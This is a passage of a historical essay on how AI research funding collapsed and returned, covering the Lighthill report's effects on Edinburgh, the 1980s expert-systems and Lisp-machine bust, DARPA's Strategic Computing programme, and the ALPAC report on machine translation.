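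None of these accounts gives the loss in pounds or in posts, and without such figures readers can easily read too much into words like "dried up". If the SRC had refused every new application in basic AI but honoured its existing grants, new money would have stopped at once, while the number of people at work would have fallen slowly over several years. If it had instead kept its spending constant and refused only requests for expensive computers, there would have been no cut in the ordinary sense. Bushell's account and the one in the overview could fit either case. The best evidence would be the council's list of AI grants for each year, with the number of staff each grant paid for.

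In 1975 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published two papers co-written by Robin Popplestone of Edinburgh, one on a computer-controlled system for assembling objects and the other on working out where objects are from their spatial relationships. Both were on hand-eye robotics, the work Lighthill had found most discouraging. They do not prove that robotics kept its funding, because work published in 1975 may have been largely finished by 1973.

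Edinburgh's work on logic is better evidence, since some of it clearly came after the report. In 1971 Robert Kowalski and Donald Kuehner published a method of automated reasoning. A restricted version became the basis of Prolog, a programming language in which the user states facts and rules and the computer searches for answers. By 1977 David Warren at Edinburgh had written an efficient Prolog compiler for the DEC-10, so researchers there must have had access by then to the kind of machine their department had wanted in 1972. Alan Bundy's group at Edinburgh used Prolog to write MECHO, which solved school mechanics problems stated in English and was the largest Prolog program of its time.

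MECHO had to understand language, apply common sense and control its own search for a solution. These are close to the abilities Lighthill listed under category B, so research of this kind survived in at least one British university. MECHO also needed less equipment than a robot did. A council that lacked confidence or money could more easily support a few logicians with access to a shared computer than a laboratory full of cameras and mechanical arms.

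Work continued outside Edinburgh too. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex and developed algorithms for computer vision that, according to Bushell, laid much of the groundwork for later image recognition. At Essex, Pat Hayes and Yorick Wilks worked in the later 1970s on how programs could represent everyday knowledge and understand language.

Britain most likely lost a planned expansion and much of its large-scale robotics, while smaller projects carried on. Michie had wanted a national effort on AI software running at full speed by about 1977, with modern languages, operating systems and equipment that every British group could use. No such effort followed in the 1970s, while American laboratories kept adding to the stock of programs he had hoped British researchers would build on.

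### Where the researchers went

The report's effect on people is easier to follow, at least for those who became well known. The nine researchers below worked at Edinburgh before or around the time of the report.

| Researcher | Work at Edinburgh | Later moves |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Gregory | Perception and bionics | Left for Bristol in 1970 |
| Christopher Longuet-Higgins | Memory, language and music | Moved to Sussex in 1974 |
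| Donald Michie | Machine intelligence and robotics | Accepted early retirement in 1982; later at the Turing Institute in Glasgow |
| Rod Burstall | Programming languages and robotics | Stayed at Edinburgh and worked on the theory of programming |
| Robin Popplestone | Robotics | Stayed until the mid-1980s, then moved to Massachusetts |
| Harry Barrow | Robot vision | At the Stanford Research Institute by 1976 |
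| Pat Hayes | Logic and knowledge representation | Moved to Essex, then to the United States in the early 1980s |
| Robert Kowalski | Automated reasoning | Moved to Imperial College London in 1975 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Doctoral research on neural networks | Received his doctorate in 1978; at Carnegie Mellon by 1982 |

All nine stayed in research. Five remained based in Britain, and four eventually went to the United States. Burstall changed subject most clearly, moving towards the theory of programming, but he stayed close to AI, which had always depended on new programming languages.

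The Lighthill report cannot have caused Gregory's move to Bristol, because he went before the SRC approached Lighthill. Popplestone left for America only after large-scale British funding had returned, so a shortage of money in the 1970s is a poor explanation for his departure. The moves between 1974 and 1976 fit the timing of a cut much better, but researchers also change jobs when funding is good, so the timing alone does not show why they moved.

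Bushell connects one of these moves, Longuet-Higgins's departure for Sussex, to the report. He judges that Longuet-Higgins's refusal to defend the department cannot have helped his relationship with Michie and probably hastened his departure. Longuet-Higgins's own position did not depend on the SRC's opinion of AI, because he held a Royal Society research professorship from 1968 until he retired in 1988. Instead, the report forced colleagues to take sides in public, which made a department that was already quarrelling a harder place for him to stay.

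In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill blamed Edinburgh's internal difficulties for the loss of both Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. Given the dates, this could be true of Gregory, but it doesn't fully explain the loss of Longuet-Higgins, because by 1974 the report had become one of those difficulties.

Like Peter Hart in California, these nine are easy to trace because they did well. The people most likely to leave AI were junior. A research assistant whose contract ended in 1974, or a student who chose another doctorate because no AI grant was available, would hardly appear in the papers of Lighthill or Michie. Hinton's case shows that a student could start in the worst years, on an unfashionable topic, and continue, but it is not evidence of how many others gave up.

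A robot-vision researcher who moves from Edinburgh to California can still contribute to the field. But if Britain restarts its research, it will lack the students he would have trained there in the meantime, and it will also lack him unless someone persuades him to return.

### How the money came back

Official opinion changed in the autumn of 1982. In September the council, by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a term that covered expert systems and related work. SERC accepted the meeting's findings, which became part of the Alvey Programme, a national effort in advanced computing that the government launched in 1983.

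In October, Needham and the Cambridge mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer completed a separate review of British AI research. Agar reports that their recommendations included strengthening Edinburgh, with a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities". John Kingman, SERC's chairman, corresponded with Lighthill about AI the same month.

Needham and Swinnerton-Dyer were unlikely people to help restore AI funding. Lighthill had listed both among those whose work or comments informed his report, and Needham had endorsed its conclusions in print. Funding could therefore return without a new generation of enthusiasts replacing the sceptics, at least one of whom now supported investment. Over the previous decade, expert systems had given AI a clearer practical use and Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project.

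The new programme's name may have helped. Needham had suggested in 1972 that the sooner people forgot the label "artificial intelligence" the better, and ten years later the research council organised its new effort around "knowledge-based systems". The term also described work much closer to Lighthill's category A, in which programs succeed by using detailed knowledge of a particular task. British AI grew again around the part of the subject that its critics had always found easiest to defend, rather than resuming where it had stopped.

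Alvey had a budget of about £350 million over five years, roughly £200 million of it from the government and the rest from industry. Only part of this was for AI, since the programme also paid for microchips, software engineering and better ways for people to use computers. Comparing the whole sum with what the SRC had spent on AI before 1973 would therefore greatly exaggerate the recovery.

The funding body took about nine and a half years to regain confidence, from the publication of Lighthill's report to the autumn of 1982. This interval does not show how long a laboratory needs to rebuild. If the SRC had changed its mind in 1976, most of the people in the table would still have been in Britain, and the restart might have been much easier. It might equally have failed, because the expert systems that persuaded funders in 1982 were still at an early stage in 1976.

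Funding could recover faster than the supply of trained researchers. A student who began a three-year doctorate at the start of Alvey in 1983 would have finished in 1986, when more than half of the five-year programme was over. Alvey's projects therefore had to rely in their first years on researchers who were already trained, recruits from other parts of computing, and people willing to come back from abroad. The recommendation to upgrade Edinburgh's staff suggests that the reviewers thought even the strongest British centre was too small. Recruitment records, such as those showing how long projects took to fill their posts, would be a better measure of the shortage.

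Lighthill was not solely to blame for the shortage of trained researchers. In 1972, before any cut, Sutherland had described it as a chicken-and-egg problem: Britain lacked good AI research because it lacked trained people, and it could not train people without good research. The lost decade mattered because Britain could have solved this problem in that time. Sutherland had proposed grants of five to seven years. If the SRC had begun them in 1973, they would have ended between 1978 and 1980, and the researchers they trained could have led projects when Alvey began.

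### Did the report help Edinburgh?

In a November 1982 letter to Kingman, quoted by Agar, Lighthill wrote that the change of direction and organisation that followed his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". He said the report had created an atmosphere in which the university could let the main AI work proceed while Michie moved to the sidelines. He named the university's principal, John Burnett, and Burnett's predecessor, Michael Swann, as witnesses.

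Michie's view was close to the opposite. He complained well into the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, he described the report's effect as a "shotgun divorce" between the side of AI that studied the mind and the side that built knowledge into machines. He called the years that followed an "AI winter" for those who had stayed in Britain.

Both men had a stake in the answer. Lighthill was defending his report just as the research council was reconsidering its policy, and his witnesses had run the university that carried out the reorganisation. Michie had lost control of the department he founded. Both accepted that the report had separated groups that used to work together, and they disagreed only about whether the separation was good for AI.

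Edinburgh's work on Prolog supports Lighthill up to a point. A department still fighting over computers and administration might have found that work harder to do, and ending the quarrels could have helped the people who remained. But the review that SERC received only weeks before his letter had called for much better staff and facilities there. The two judgements do not strictly contradict each other, since a laboratory can do excellent work while short of both, but "flourish" is a generous word for a department in that position.

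The report may not deserve much credit for the reorganisation either. The university had already considered separating Longuet-Higgins's group because of the earlier quarrels, and it could have done so without a national review that damaged confidence in the whole subject. After 1973, both the new arrangements and the funder's scepticism affected Edinburgh. In his letter, Lighthill credits the report with the benefits of the new arrangements but doesn't count the harm from the scepticism. A fairer comparison would be with an Edinburgh that had settled its quarrels and also received the special encouragement the SRC's own panel recommended, and by that comparison the report probably did harm.

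In a 1986 interview, Lighthill said that AI had developed very much as he forecast. He had some grounds for this, since the successful systems of the time relied on specialist knowledge, as he had predicted. His forecast that the field would break apart is weaker evidence of foresight in Britain, because he had helped create the atmosphere in which the SRC then acted. He had acknowledged in the report that the council's decisions could strongly influence the future of British AI.

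## Company and programme records: the expert-systems bust

When British funders returned to AI in 1982, they built their new programme around expert systems. Companies were investing far more money in the same technology. According to Senator, estimates typically put commercial investment at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. The market collapsed within a few years. The reasons appear in company histories and government budgets, which also show that businesses selling general-purpose AI tools and machines lost the most. Some of the research those businesses had drawn on continued.

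### What the rules cost

The best-known expert system was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned a customer's requirements into a specification for a working VAX computer, a job DEC had failed to automate with a conventional program. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, which puts the savings at $25 million a year. *Communications of the ACM* reports that DEC claimed savings of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system together.

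The first release of XCON had 480 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that seven years later it had 6,200, about half of which changed every year. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a paper by DEC's own specialists in Communications of the ACM, reported that by 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

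These numbers give a rough idea of the workload:

- Rules changed per year: 6,200 / 2 = 3,100
- Changes per person per year: 3,100 / 59, or about 53

That is about one rule a week per specialist. The true rate may have been higher, since the 59 also looked after other systems and the two figures are two years apart. Even so, changing a rule took much more work than typing it in.

Writing rules from scratch could be slower still. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's programme, reports that MYCIN, a Stanford system for diagnosing blood infections, took 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, about 24 rules per person-year, a system with 10,000 rules would take about 420 person-years. MYCIN's builders were also inventing the method, so later teams probably worked faster, but even a team ten times as fast would need about 42 person-years.

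DEC could afford to maintain XCON because it sold so many computers. The savings from such a system grow with the number of orders, while the cost of maintaining it depends mainly on how many rules it has and how often the products change. If each specialist cost $100,000 a year, DEC's 59 would cost $5.9 million, far less than either estimate of the savings. A company with an equally complicated product range but a tenth of the orders would save only $2.5 million to $4 million and need nearly as many specialists, so it would lose money.

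Most customers were more like the second company. Communications of the ACM reports that they struggled to build the skills needed to use the software, and that a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. XCON's savings were probably real, but they gave a misleading impression of the industry.

### Brittleness and the problem with shells

Expert systems were also brittle. Their answers became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered, with little warning to the user. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems*, during the boom, that a typical system focused narrowly on one task and often did not record the limits of its knowledge. A program with rules only for blood infections might name an infection for a patient who had some other illness. The user had to know enough to reject the answer, which reduced the value of a system meant to replace scarce expertise.

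Senator adds that the tasks were often too small a part of someone's job to matter much. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's time, so even a perfect diagnostic program would not let a doctor treat many more patients. In a large company, the expert system also had to work with the main database. For example, several airline employees might handle one reservation over a few days, and a stand-alone program could not easily keep track of it.

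Start-ups hoped to avoid the cost of building each system separately by selling "shells", which are expert systems with the specialist knowledge removed. A shell keeps the part that draws conclusions from rules, and the customer supplies the rules. Stanford researchers had made one from MYCIN and called it EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN".

In Senator's account, customers wanted finished systems for their own industry, and shells did not turn out to be a viable business. Shells had looked like a good product because a company could write one program and sell it many times, but most of the cost of an expert system was in obtaining the knowledge, which buyers of a shell still had to do themselves.

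Relational databases, like expert systems, began with disputed ideas, developed through prototypes, and reached the market through start-ups with university connections, according to Communications of the ACM. Yet database companies such as Oracle prospered. One likely reason is that a business buying a database already had customer records and accounts to put in it, whereas a business buying an expert-system shell had to interview its experts first. The lack of a general product was therefore a weakness of expert systems in particular, and would have hurt sales even if every government had kept funding AI.

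### Why the Lisp machines lost

Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which both grew out of MIT, built workstations with special processors for running Lisp. Texas Instruments and Xerox sold machines for the same market. The machines ran Lisp programs fast and had unusually good tools for writing them, but they were very expensive.

Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to far more customers than the makers of specialised machines had, so they could spread design costs over more sales. If a new processor costs $20 million to design, for example, a company that sells 2,000 machines must recover $10,000 from each buyer, while one that sells 100,000 needs only $200. The larger company can also afford to design its next processor sooner. Senator concludes that the specialised machines could not keep up.

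Lisp lost ground to languages such as C and C++. General Motors, a major investor in Teknowledge, insisted that the start-up write its expert systems in C, according to Roland and Shiman. A customer who could run an expert system in C on an ordinary workstation had little reason to buy a Lisp machine. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics followed in the 1990s.

These bankruptcies are weak evidence that AI research was in trouble. Even if expert systems had kept selling, the software would probably have moved to Sun's machines. The change had started by the time attendance at AI conferences peaked. Stone counted 110 exhibitors at the 1986 AAAI conference and described an industry in transition, with more commercial AI and less hype than the year before.

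### What became of the software companies

The four best-known companies specialising in expert systems outlasted the Lisp-machine makers. The table combines details from Senator and from Roland and Shiman.

| Company | Main business | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Teknowledge | Shells and consulting | Merged with American Cimflex in 1989; left the stock market in 1993; closed between 2007 and 2010 |
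| IntelliCorp | The KEE shell, then custom systems | Sold its assets to Tricentis in 2019 |
| Inference Corporation | The ART shell | Another company bought it in 1999 |
| Carnegie Group | Expert-system services and tools | The British firm Logica bought it in 1998 |

All four were still operating ten years after the market collapsed. But they were prominent companies, and most start-ups of the early 1980s disappeared. New companies could also succeed during the slump. According to the National Research Council, Gensym, which an MIT graduate founded in 1986, built a substantial business on a tool for developing intelligent systems.

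The survivors often had to change what they sold. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote expert systems, invited 19 other computer scientists to found Teknowledge with him, and each put in a few thousand dollars. Its smaller shell, M.1, cost $12,000. In 1984 DARPA chose the company to develop ABE, a much more ambitious tool that would let different kinds of AI software work together. The first contract was worth $1.8 million over two years, and in 1986 the programme manager asked for another $5.4 million.

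Teknowledge delivered ABE late and without much of what it had promised. DARPA's second contract did not cover translating ABE from Lisp into C, so the company had to pay for that itself. When the contract ended, Teknowledge closed its research division and went back to consulting and custom software.

IntelliCorp followed a similar path. It began in 1980 as a genetics software company and launched KEE in late 1983, when it was almost out of money. DARPA gave it $1.3 million in 1984 to turn KEE into a more general tool, and a further order provided $2.8 million over the next five years. The company produced a prototype with some of the planned features, but never the complete tool. It then earned most of its income by designing expert systems for individual customers.

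Roland and Shiman tell both stories partly through interviews with people who worked at the companies. These people might be expected to defend their own work, but they admit to failures, which makes the interviews more credible. DARPA commissioned the history, then withdrew its funding. The historians never had full access to the agency's files, and they got many of their best documents from the homes of former employees.

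### Where the staff went

Two careers from these companies show what could happen to staff. Richard Fikes, who led IntelliCorp's DARPA project, left in October 1987 for a research post at Stanford because he wanted more stable funding. His departure damaged the project because the remaining researchers each worked on their own part and nobody integrated the parts. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who ran Teknowledge's research division, took responsibility for ABE's failure and returned to consulting, then became chairman of the merged company.

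Conrad Bock had a less senior job. He joined IntelliCorp in 1983 after taking a Stanford master's degree that Feigenbaum had designed to prepare students for practical AI work, and was still there when Roland and Shiman wrote their history. He told them that working on KEE had given him the equivalent of a doctoral education.

As at Edinburgh, the people who are easy to trace are those who stayed close to AI. A full list of the graduates of Feigenbaum's programme would be a better sample.

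Job losses in large companies would need more careful interpretation. According to McDermott and colleagues, Roger Schank of Yale complained at the 1984 AAAI panel that many corporate AI groups consisted of people who had only been on the edge of the field, and in many cases had simply read an AI book. If such an engineer went back to ordinary programming in 1989, the field lost little research skill, even though the company had one fewer AI employee.

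University professors, such as those at Manchester, mostly kept their posts, but grants and student places became scarcer. According to Communications of the ACM, start-up investors withdrew almost completely, and AI groups inside companies could no longer count on special treatment. The job market in 1990 was therefore much worse for graduates than for professors.

### Strategic Computing's budget

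DARPA's Strategic Computing programme was the largest American public investment in AI during the boom. It aimed to produce a robot vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots and a battle management system for the navy. Not all of its planned $1 billion was for AI. The programme also paid for computer architectures and gallium arsenide chips, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology.

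The National Research Council reports federal AI funding with and without the programme. The first column below is the difference between the two. The other columns show funding for basic AI research, which the council counts separately. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Strategic Computing | DARPA, basic | Other defence, basic | Civilian agencies, basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 49 | 21.6 | 10.5 | 12 |
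| 1985 | 63 | 34.1 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| 1986 | 116 | 41 | 17 | 23.5 |
| 1987 | 92 | 44 | 15 | 26.5 |
| 1988 | 115 | 36 | 15 | 35 |

Strategic Computing's AI funding fell by about a fifth in 1987 and then returned almost to its 1986 level. DARPA's basic research funding first fell in 1988, by $8 million, or 18%. Civilian agencies increased their spending by $8.5 million that year, so total basic research funding stayed at about $86 million.

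The new civilian money did not necessarily go to the laboratories that had lost DARPA funding. Civilian agencies funded AI for purposes such as health care and space exploration, so a robotics laboratory with a military contract might have had nothing suitable to offer them.

Counting Strategic Computing, applied research rose from 58% of federal AI funding in 1984 to 69% in 1988. About 60% of Strategic Computing's money went to industry, and most of its main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies, so cuts to the programme affected many people outside university AI. The shift to applied research also made the field's funding more dependent on products that military customers wanted.

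Funding had grown faster than the supply of researchers. Annual funding for the DARPA office's AI work was due to rise from $14 million to $44 million, according to Roland and Shiman. In 1984 Schank recalled a DARPA official telling him that the agency had more research money than researchers to fund. Britain's Alvey Programme was also short of researchers.

### How DARPA lost interest

The programme set ambitious goals for expert systems. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them per second. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that would apply 12,000 per second. It also wanted general tools that engineers could reuse for many tasks, so it hired Teknowledge and IntelliCorp.

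In the autumn of 1987 Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took charge of DARPA's computing office. He had already argued in an encyclopedia article that AI had no unifying principles and that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks. On his first trip to the west coast he summoned the contractors one at a time to a large dining hall. Each had 15 minutes or less to justify their funding, an experience Fikes described as "Kafkaesque".

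Schwartz let the contracts with Teknowledge and IntelliCorp continue, but he told both companies to expect less than full funding and no further support for their tools. They had until the end of the 1990 financial year to produce whatever they could.

Roland and Shiman judge that a general expert system was impossible with the knowledge of the time. The changing forecasts of Hayes-Roth, who had every reason to be optimistic, support this judgment. In a 1987 article, he gave the goal as systems with 10,000 rules or more, well below DARPA's original target. In the 1992 revision, he made no predictions about speed and noted that researchers still had no theory of how to make such systems larger while keeping them understandable.

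If that judgement is right, stopping work on general tools set AI back less than the size of the contracts suggests. But Schwartz, like Lighthill, was already sceptical of much of the field, not just those tools, when he began his review.

In Roland and Shiman's account, DARPA's leaders let the programme fade as the agency turned to high-performance computing. The leaders did not formally declare the whole programme a failure.

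### The autonomous land vehicle

The robot vehicle met its last major target shortly before DARPA abandoned it. Martin Marietta, the defence contractor in charge, had struggled at first to make the vehicle follow a road. By the summer of 1987 it could cross open country on a route it had planned from a digital map, steering around bushes, gullies and rocks. In November it reached the required top speed of 20 km/h on a road and averaged 14 km/h, above the required average of 10 km/h.

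DARPA officials and outside researchers reviewed the project the next day. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's work but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He thought the company spent too much time looking for existing techniques to pass the next demonstration, instead of integrating new research. DARPA dropped the performance targets and kept the vehicle as a shared test bed for university researchers.

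Few researchers used DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle as a test bed. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and running the test bed would cost $3–4 million a year. The army also showed little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. Development stopped in late 1987, the date usually given for the vehicle's end, but DARPA didn't cancel the project until April 1988, and Martin Marietta stopped work the following winter.

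The loss of funding is hard to explain by technical failure alone. The vehicle met its contract requirements in 1987, and its main weakness was that neither the army nor the researchers wanted it enough to pay for it. Navy commanders, by contrast, worked closely with DARPA on the battle management system, which became the most successful of the three original applications.

### The end of the Fifth Generation project

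Fear of Japan had helped launch Strategic Computing. Feigenbaum led a campaign that presented Japan's Fifth Generation project as a serious economic threat and called for a national American response, as Communications of the ACM recounts. The project ran from 1982 to 1992 and produced working parallel computers for logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules, but these machines had little commercial success.

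The specialised Japanese computers faced the same competition from cheap general-purpose machines as the American ones. The Japanese government still continued to pursue advanced computing. In 1992 it began another long research programme, Real World Computing, which gave more attention to neural networks and to incomplete or uncertain information.

### The same work under other names

Many rule-based systems remained in use after people stopped calling them "expert systems". In the 1980s people used the term for almost anything that automated a complicated process with written rules. According to Communications of the ACM, software companies sold the same basic idea as "business logic" in the 1990s. Suppose a bank's program refused any loan that would take a customer's repayments above 40% of income. A salesman in 1985 might have called that rule part of an expert system, but by 1995 the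 bank's programmers would have called it business logic.

Some users had changed the name for a more respectable reason. According to the National Research Council, the word "expert" implied a certain level of performance, so they preferred "knowledge-based system", which only described the technology. The change made the claims more accurate, even if it also helped to protect a budget.

"Decision support" was a similarly useful term because it implied that a person would make the final decision. "Data mining" is a less clear case, because it usually meant using machine-learning methods to find patterns in large databases, whereas expert-system developers had written rules based on interviews. A researcher who moved from expert systems to data mining might keep the same job and customers but would need new technical skills, so some of what looks like relabelling was a real change of subject.

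Relabelling kept people employed in related work, which would make them easier to hire if AI funding returned. But a manager looking for experienced AI staff in 1995 could easily have missed someone whose last three projects were officially about business software.

Senator distinguishes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", inflated hopes fail and funding disappears. In "realism", people learn the limits of a technology and use it as one component among others. In "explosion", the technology transforms the world as its supporters hoped. He classes expert systems under disillusionment, but his account of how database companies later built rule processing into their products fits realism almost as well.

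Senator also blames the attitude of AI researchers during the boom. They believed qualified people were so scarce that they could choose among many sponsors, and he thinks this attitude probably discouraged some future sponsors. His explanation is plausible, but the cost of the rules and competition from cheaper machines would have caused a slump even if researchers had been more modest.

### McDermott's worst case, five years later

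In 1984 Drew McDermott (not John McDermott, who designed XCON) described a worst case for AI "five years from now", in 1989, though he didn't expect it to happen. Communications of the ACM later judged that by the end of the decade events were unfolding "just as described", but only some of the details matched.

| McDermott's worst case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because autonomous vehicles "fail to roll" | The vehicle met its 1987 target; DARPA cancelled it in 1988 and let the programme fade | Partly right |
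| The Fifth Generation project goes nowhere, and Japan immediately leaves computing | The project had little commercial success by 1992; Japan then funded a new programme | Half right |
| Every start-up fails | Most did, but the four leading software companies survived until at least 1998 | Mostly right |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Many companies withdrew; DEC still had 59 specialists in 1989, and some companies kept expanding their use of expert systems | Partly right |
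| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Federal funding for basic AI research was steady in 1988; grants later became harder to get | Wrong |
| Everybody renames their projects | Many did, but universities kept teaching AI under its own name | Mostly right |

McDermott's predictions were most accurate about companies and least accurate about public money. Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA, told the same panel that government funding was hard to start but likely to continue for some time once begun. The budgets up to 1988 support his view. Schank had expected disappointed company presidents to complain to senior defence officials and turn them against AI. DARPA did turn against much of AI, but Schwartz's reasons were largely scientific, and he had formed them before he joined the agency.

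McDermott described his worst case in such absolute terms that parts of it were almost certain to be wrong, so judging him by the number of correct predictions would be unfair. His more useful insight was that several funding sources could fail at about the same time because they depended on the same expectations. An AI researcher who lost a DARPA contract in 1988 could not easily join a start-up instead, because investors had lost confidence too.

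### What survived, and when money returned

Carnegie Mellon's work on self-driving vehicles continued after DARPA cancelled Martin Marietta's project. Its researchers had their own vehicle, Navlab, a van with room for computers and several graduate students. It moved at only 10 centimetres per second in early tests, but the team could take risks because it did not have to prepare for a public demonstration every year. DARPA had cut the Navlab project too, cancelling a planned second van and an option for three more during a budget squeeze in 1986.

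Funding for robot vehicles returned fairly quickly. Congress brought the military's robotics projects together in one office in 1990, and the 1991 Gulf War increased interest in unmanned weapons. That year Erik Mettala, a DARPA manager, began a new set of vehicle programmes. They were explicitly for military use and, unlike the first project, had the army's full support.

The new programmes began about three years after the cancellation in April 1988. Carnegie Mellon used some of the new money to build a second vehicle from an army truck, which reached about 100 km/h on the highway. It steered with neural networks, a technology that Strategic Computing had largely dismissed. By 1995 there had been five Navlab vehicles.

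The new programmes could start from a working laboratory because Carnegie Mellon had never stopped. If its team had broken up in 1988, DARPA would have had to hire people and rebuild the software before making further progress, and three years without funding might have turned into a much longer delay. Navlab is only one case, and it had an unusually strong university behind it. (DARPA's speech research also made good progress during these years.)

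General AI research took longer to recover. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included basic AI, was still falling in 1996. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalled that concern about a winter continued through 1993–95, when AAAI was trying to persuade others that the field could still solve important problems. The recovery might therefore be dated to 1991 for AI work on military vehicles, but later than 1996 for basic research that depended on DARPA's budget.

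## Two programmes stopped and restarted: machine translation and speech recognition

Carnegie Mellon could restart its vehicle research quickly because its team had stayed together. Machine translation and speech recognition are harder cases. In each, the main American sponsor gave up on a whole line of research and returned to it about eight years later for speech and roughly twenty years later for translation. Much of the method that eventually worked in both came from IBM, which had kept funding its own speech research.

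### What the ALPAC committee found

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated 49 carefully chosen Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. John Hutchins (2001) judges in *Machine translation over fifty years* that the demonstration had little scientific value but impressed people enough to start large-scale American funding.

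In April 1964 the sponsors of machine translation research, the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess what their funding was producing. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories led the committee, and two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. The committee agreed that an agency could support such research either because it was intellectually challenging and relevant to the agency's mission, or because it promised early practical benefits. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the committee then judged machine translation only on the practical benefits.

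By those standards, the case for more money was weak. One government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The Air Force waited at least 65 days for a translation from an outside contractor and 109 days for one from its own machine system, mainly because of editing and production.

Skipping the editing saved money but cost readers time. ALPAC assumed that people needed twice as long to read raw machine output as to read a good human translation. Suppose a human translation costs H, a machine translation costs M, and one person's time reading the human version costs r. With n readers, the totals are:

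- Human translation: H + nr
- Unedited machine translation: M + 2nr

The machine is cheaper only if n is less than (H − M) / r. ALPAC put this break-even point at about 20 readers.

The committee reported in November 1966 that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor but criticises one comparison, in which the committee printed recent translations of ordinary scientific text, some from experimental prototypes, alongside sentences from the 1954 demonstration and observed that the older ones were more readable. IBM and Georgetown had built the 1954 program to handle only a restricted set of sentences, so it was bound to do well on them. The committee also considered only the American government's need to read Russian. A machinery exporter that needed manuals in five languages might have reached a different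 conclusion.

ALPAC wanted some of the research to continue. Pierce asked the National Science Foundation to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, on a fairly large scale. Slocum (1985) points out that the sponsors followed most of the committee's advice but cut spending on computational linguistics instead of raising it.

### How much stopped

ALPAC said the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in ten years. Hutchins puts the true figure for American translation research nearer $12–13 million, or a little over $1 million a year. ALPAC's total included $1.4 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation, and $11.9 million in military grants, some of which probably paid for computer equipment.

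Many of the projects had also ended before the committee reported. The dates below come from Hutchins's two histories and from Slocum.

| University | End of project or of its government funding |
|---|---|
| Washington | 1962 |
| Michigan | 1962 |
| Georgetown | 1963 |
| Harvard | 1964 |
| MIT | 1965 |
| Wayne State | 1972 |
| Texas | 1975, with a further grant from 1977 to 1980 |

Five of these seven projects had stopped by the time ALPAC published its report. Those at Harvard and MIT might have ended sooner because sponsors were waiting for the committee's verdict, but this cannot explain the three earlier cases. The trouble started before the critical report, as it did at Edinburgh before Lighthill's. The ALPAC report's clearest effect was to discourage sponsors from replacing the old projects with new ones. According to Slocum (1985), in *A Survey of Machine Translation*, the government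 was funding only three projects by 1973 and none by late 1975.

The length of the gap depends on what counts as a return. Slocum still found no American government funding for translation research in 1985, 19 years after ALPAC. Hutchins dates the change in official attitudes to about 1992, by which time ARPA was supporting the subject again. By that date the gap lasted about 26 years, interrupted by the Texas grant of 1977–1980.

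### Who carried on with translation

American agencies kept using machine translation long after they stopped funding research on it. Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project, left in 1962 and later developed a commercial system called Systran. The Air Force installed it in 1970, and the European Commission bought a version in 1976. Georgetown's program stayed in use at Oak Ridge National Laboratory until at least 1979. Its users had no other quick way to scan Russian physics papers, but nobody made significant changes to it after delivery, partly because it had become too complicated to modify.

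Research also continued in the United States with private money. In 1971 Brigham Young University began a project to translate Mormon religious texts. When the project wound down around 1980, some of its programmers joined Weidner, a translation software company, and most of the others founded a competitor, ALPS. The university's project ran throughout the interval between the two Texas grants, so American research on machine translation never stopped completely.

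The Texas project, METAL, shows what a restart could look like. By 1974 its program had 80,000 lines of code and worked through 14 stages. After a two-year interruption, the developers rewrote it in Lisp with about 4,000 lines and three stages, and cut the computing it needed by a factor of ten. The German company Siemens, which wanted to translate technical documents, became its only sponsor in 1980. The project survived the interruption, and rewriting the program probably improved it, although the team could have done that without losing its funding.

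Canada had a stronger reason to continue, because its government needed more English–French translation than human translators could supply. A University of Montreal group built Météo, which translated weather reports. By the early 1980s it handled over 24,000 words a day, translating 90–95% of them correctly and passing the rest to people. Météo worked well because forecasters already used a small vocabulary and a consistent style.

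The same group then tried aircraft maintenance manuals and failed a cost test much like ALPAC's. Slocum gives these costs per word:

- Machine: 6 cents to translate + 10 cents to edit = 16 cents
- Human: 8 cents to translate + 4 cents to edit = 12 cents

The Canadian government cancelled the project in 1981, partly because of the country's economic problems. Research groups at Grenoble in France and Saarbrücken in Germany kept going, and in the 1980s most of Japan's large computer companies developed translation software.

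None of these countries is a clean comparison for the United States, because research budgets also fell elsewhere after ALPAC, including in countries with quite different translation needs (Hutchins, 1978).

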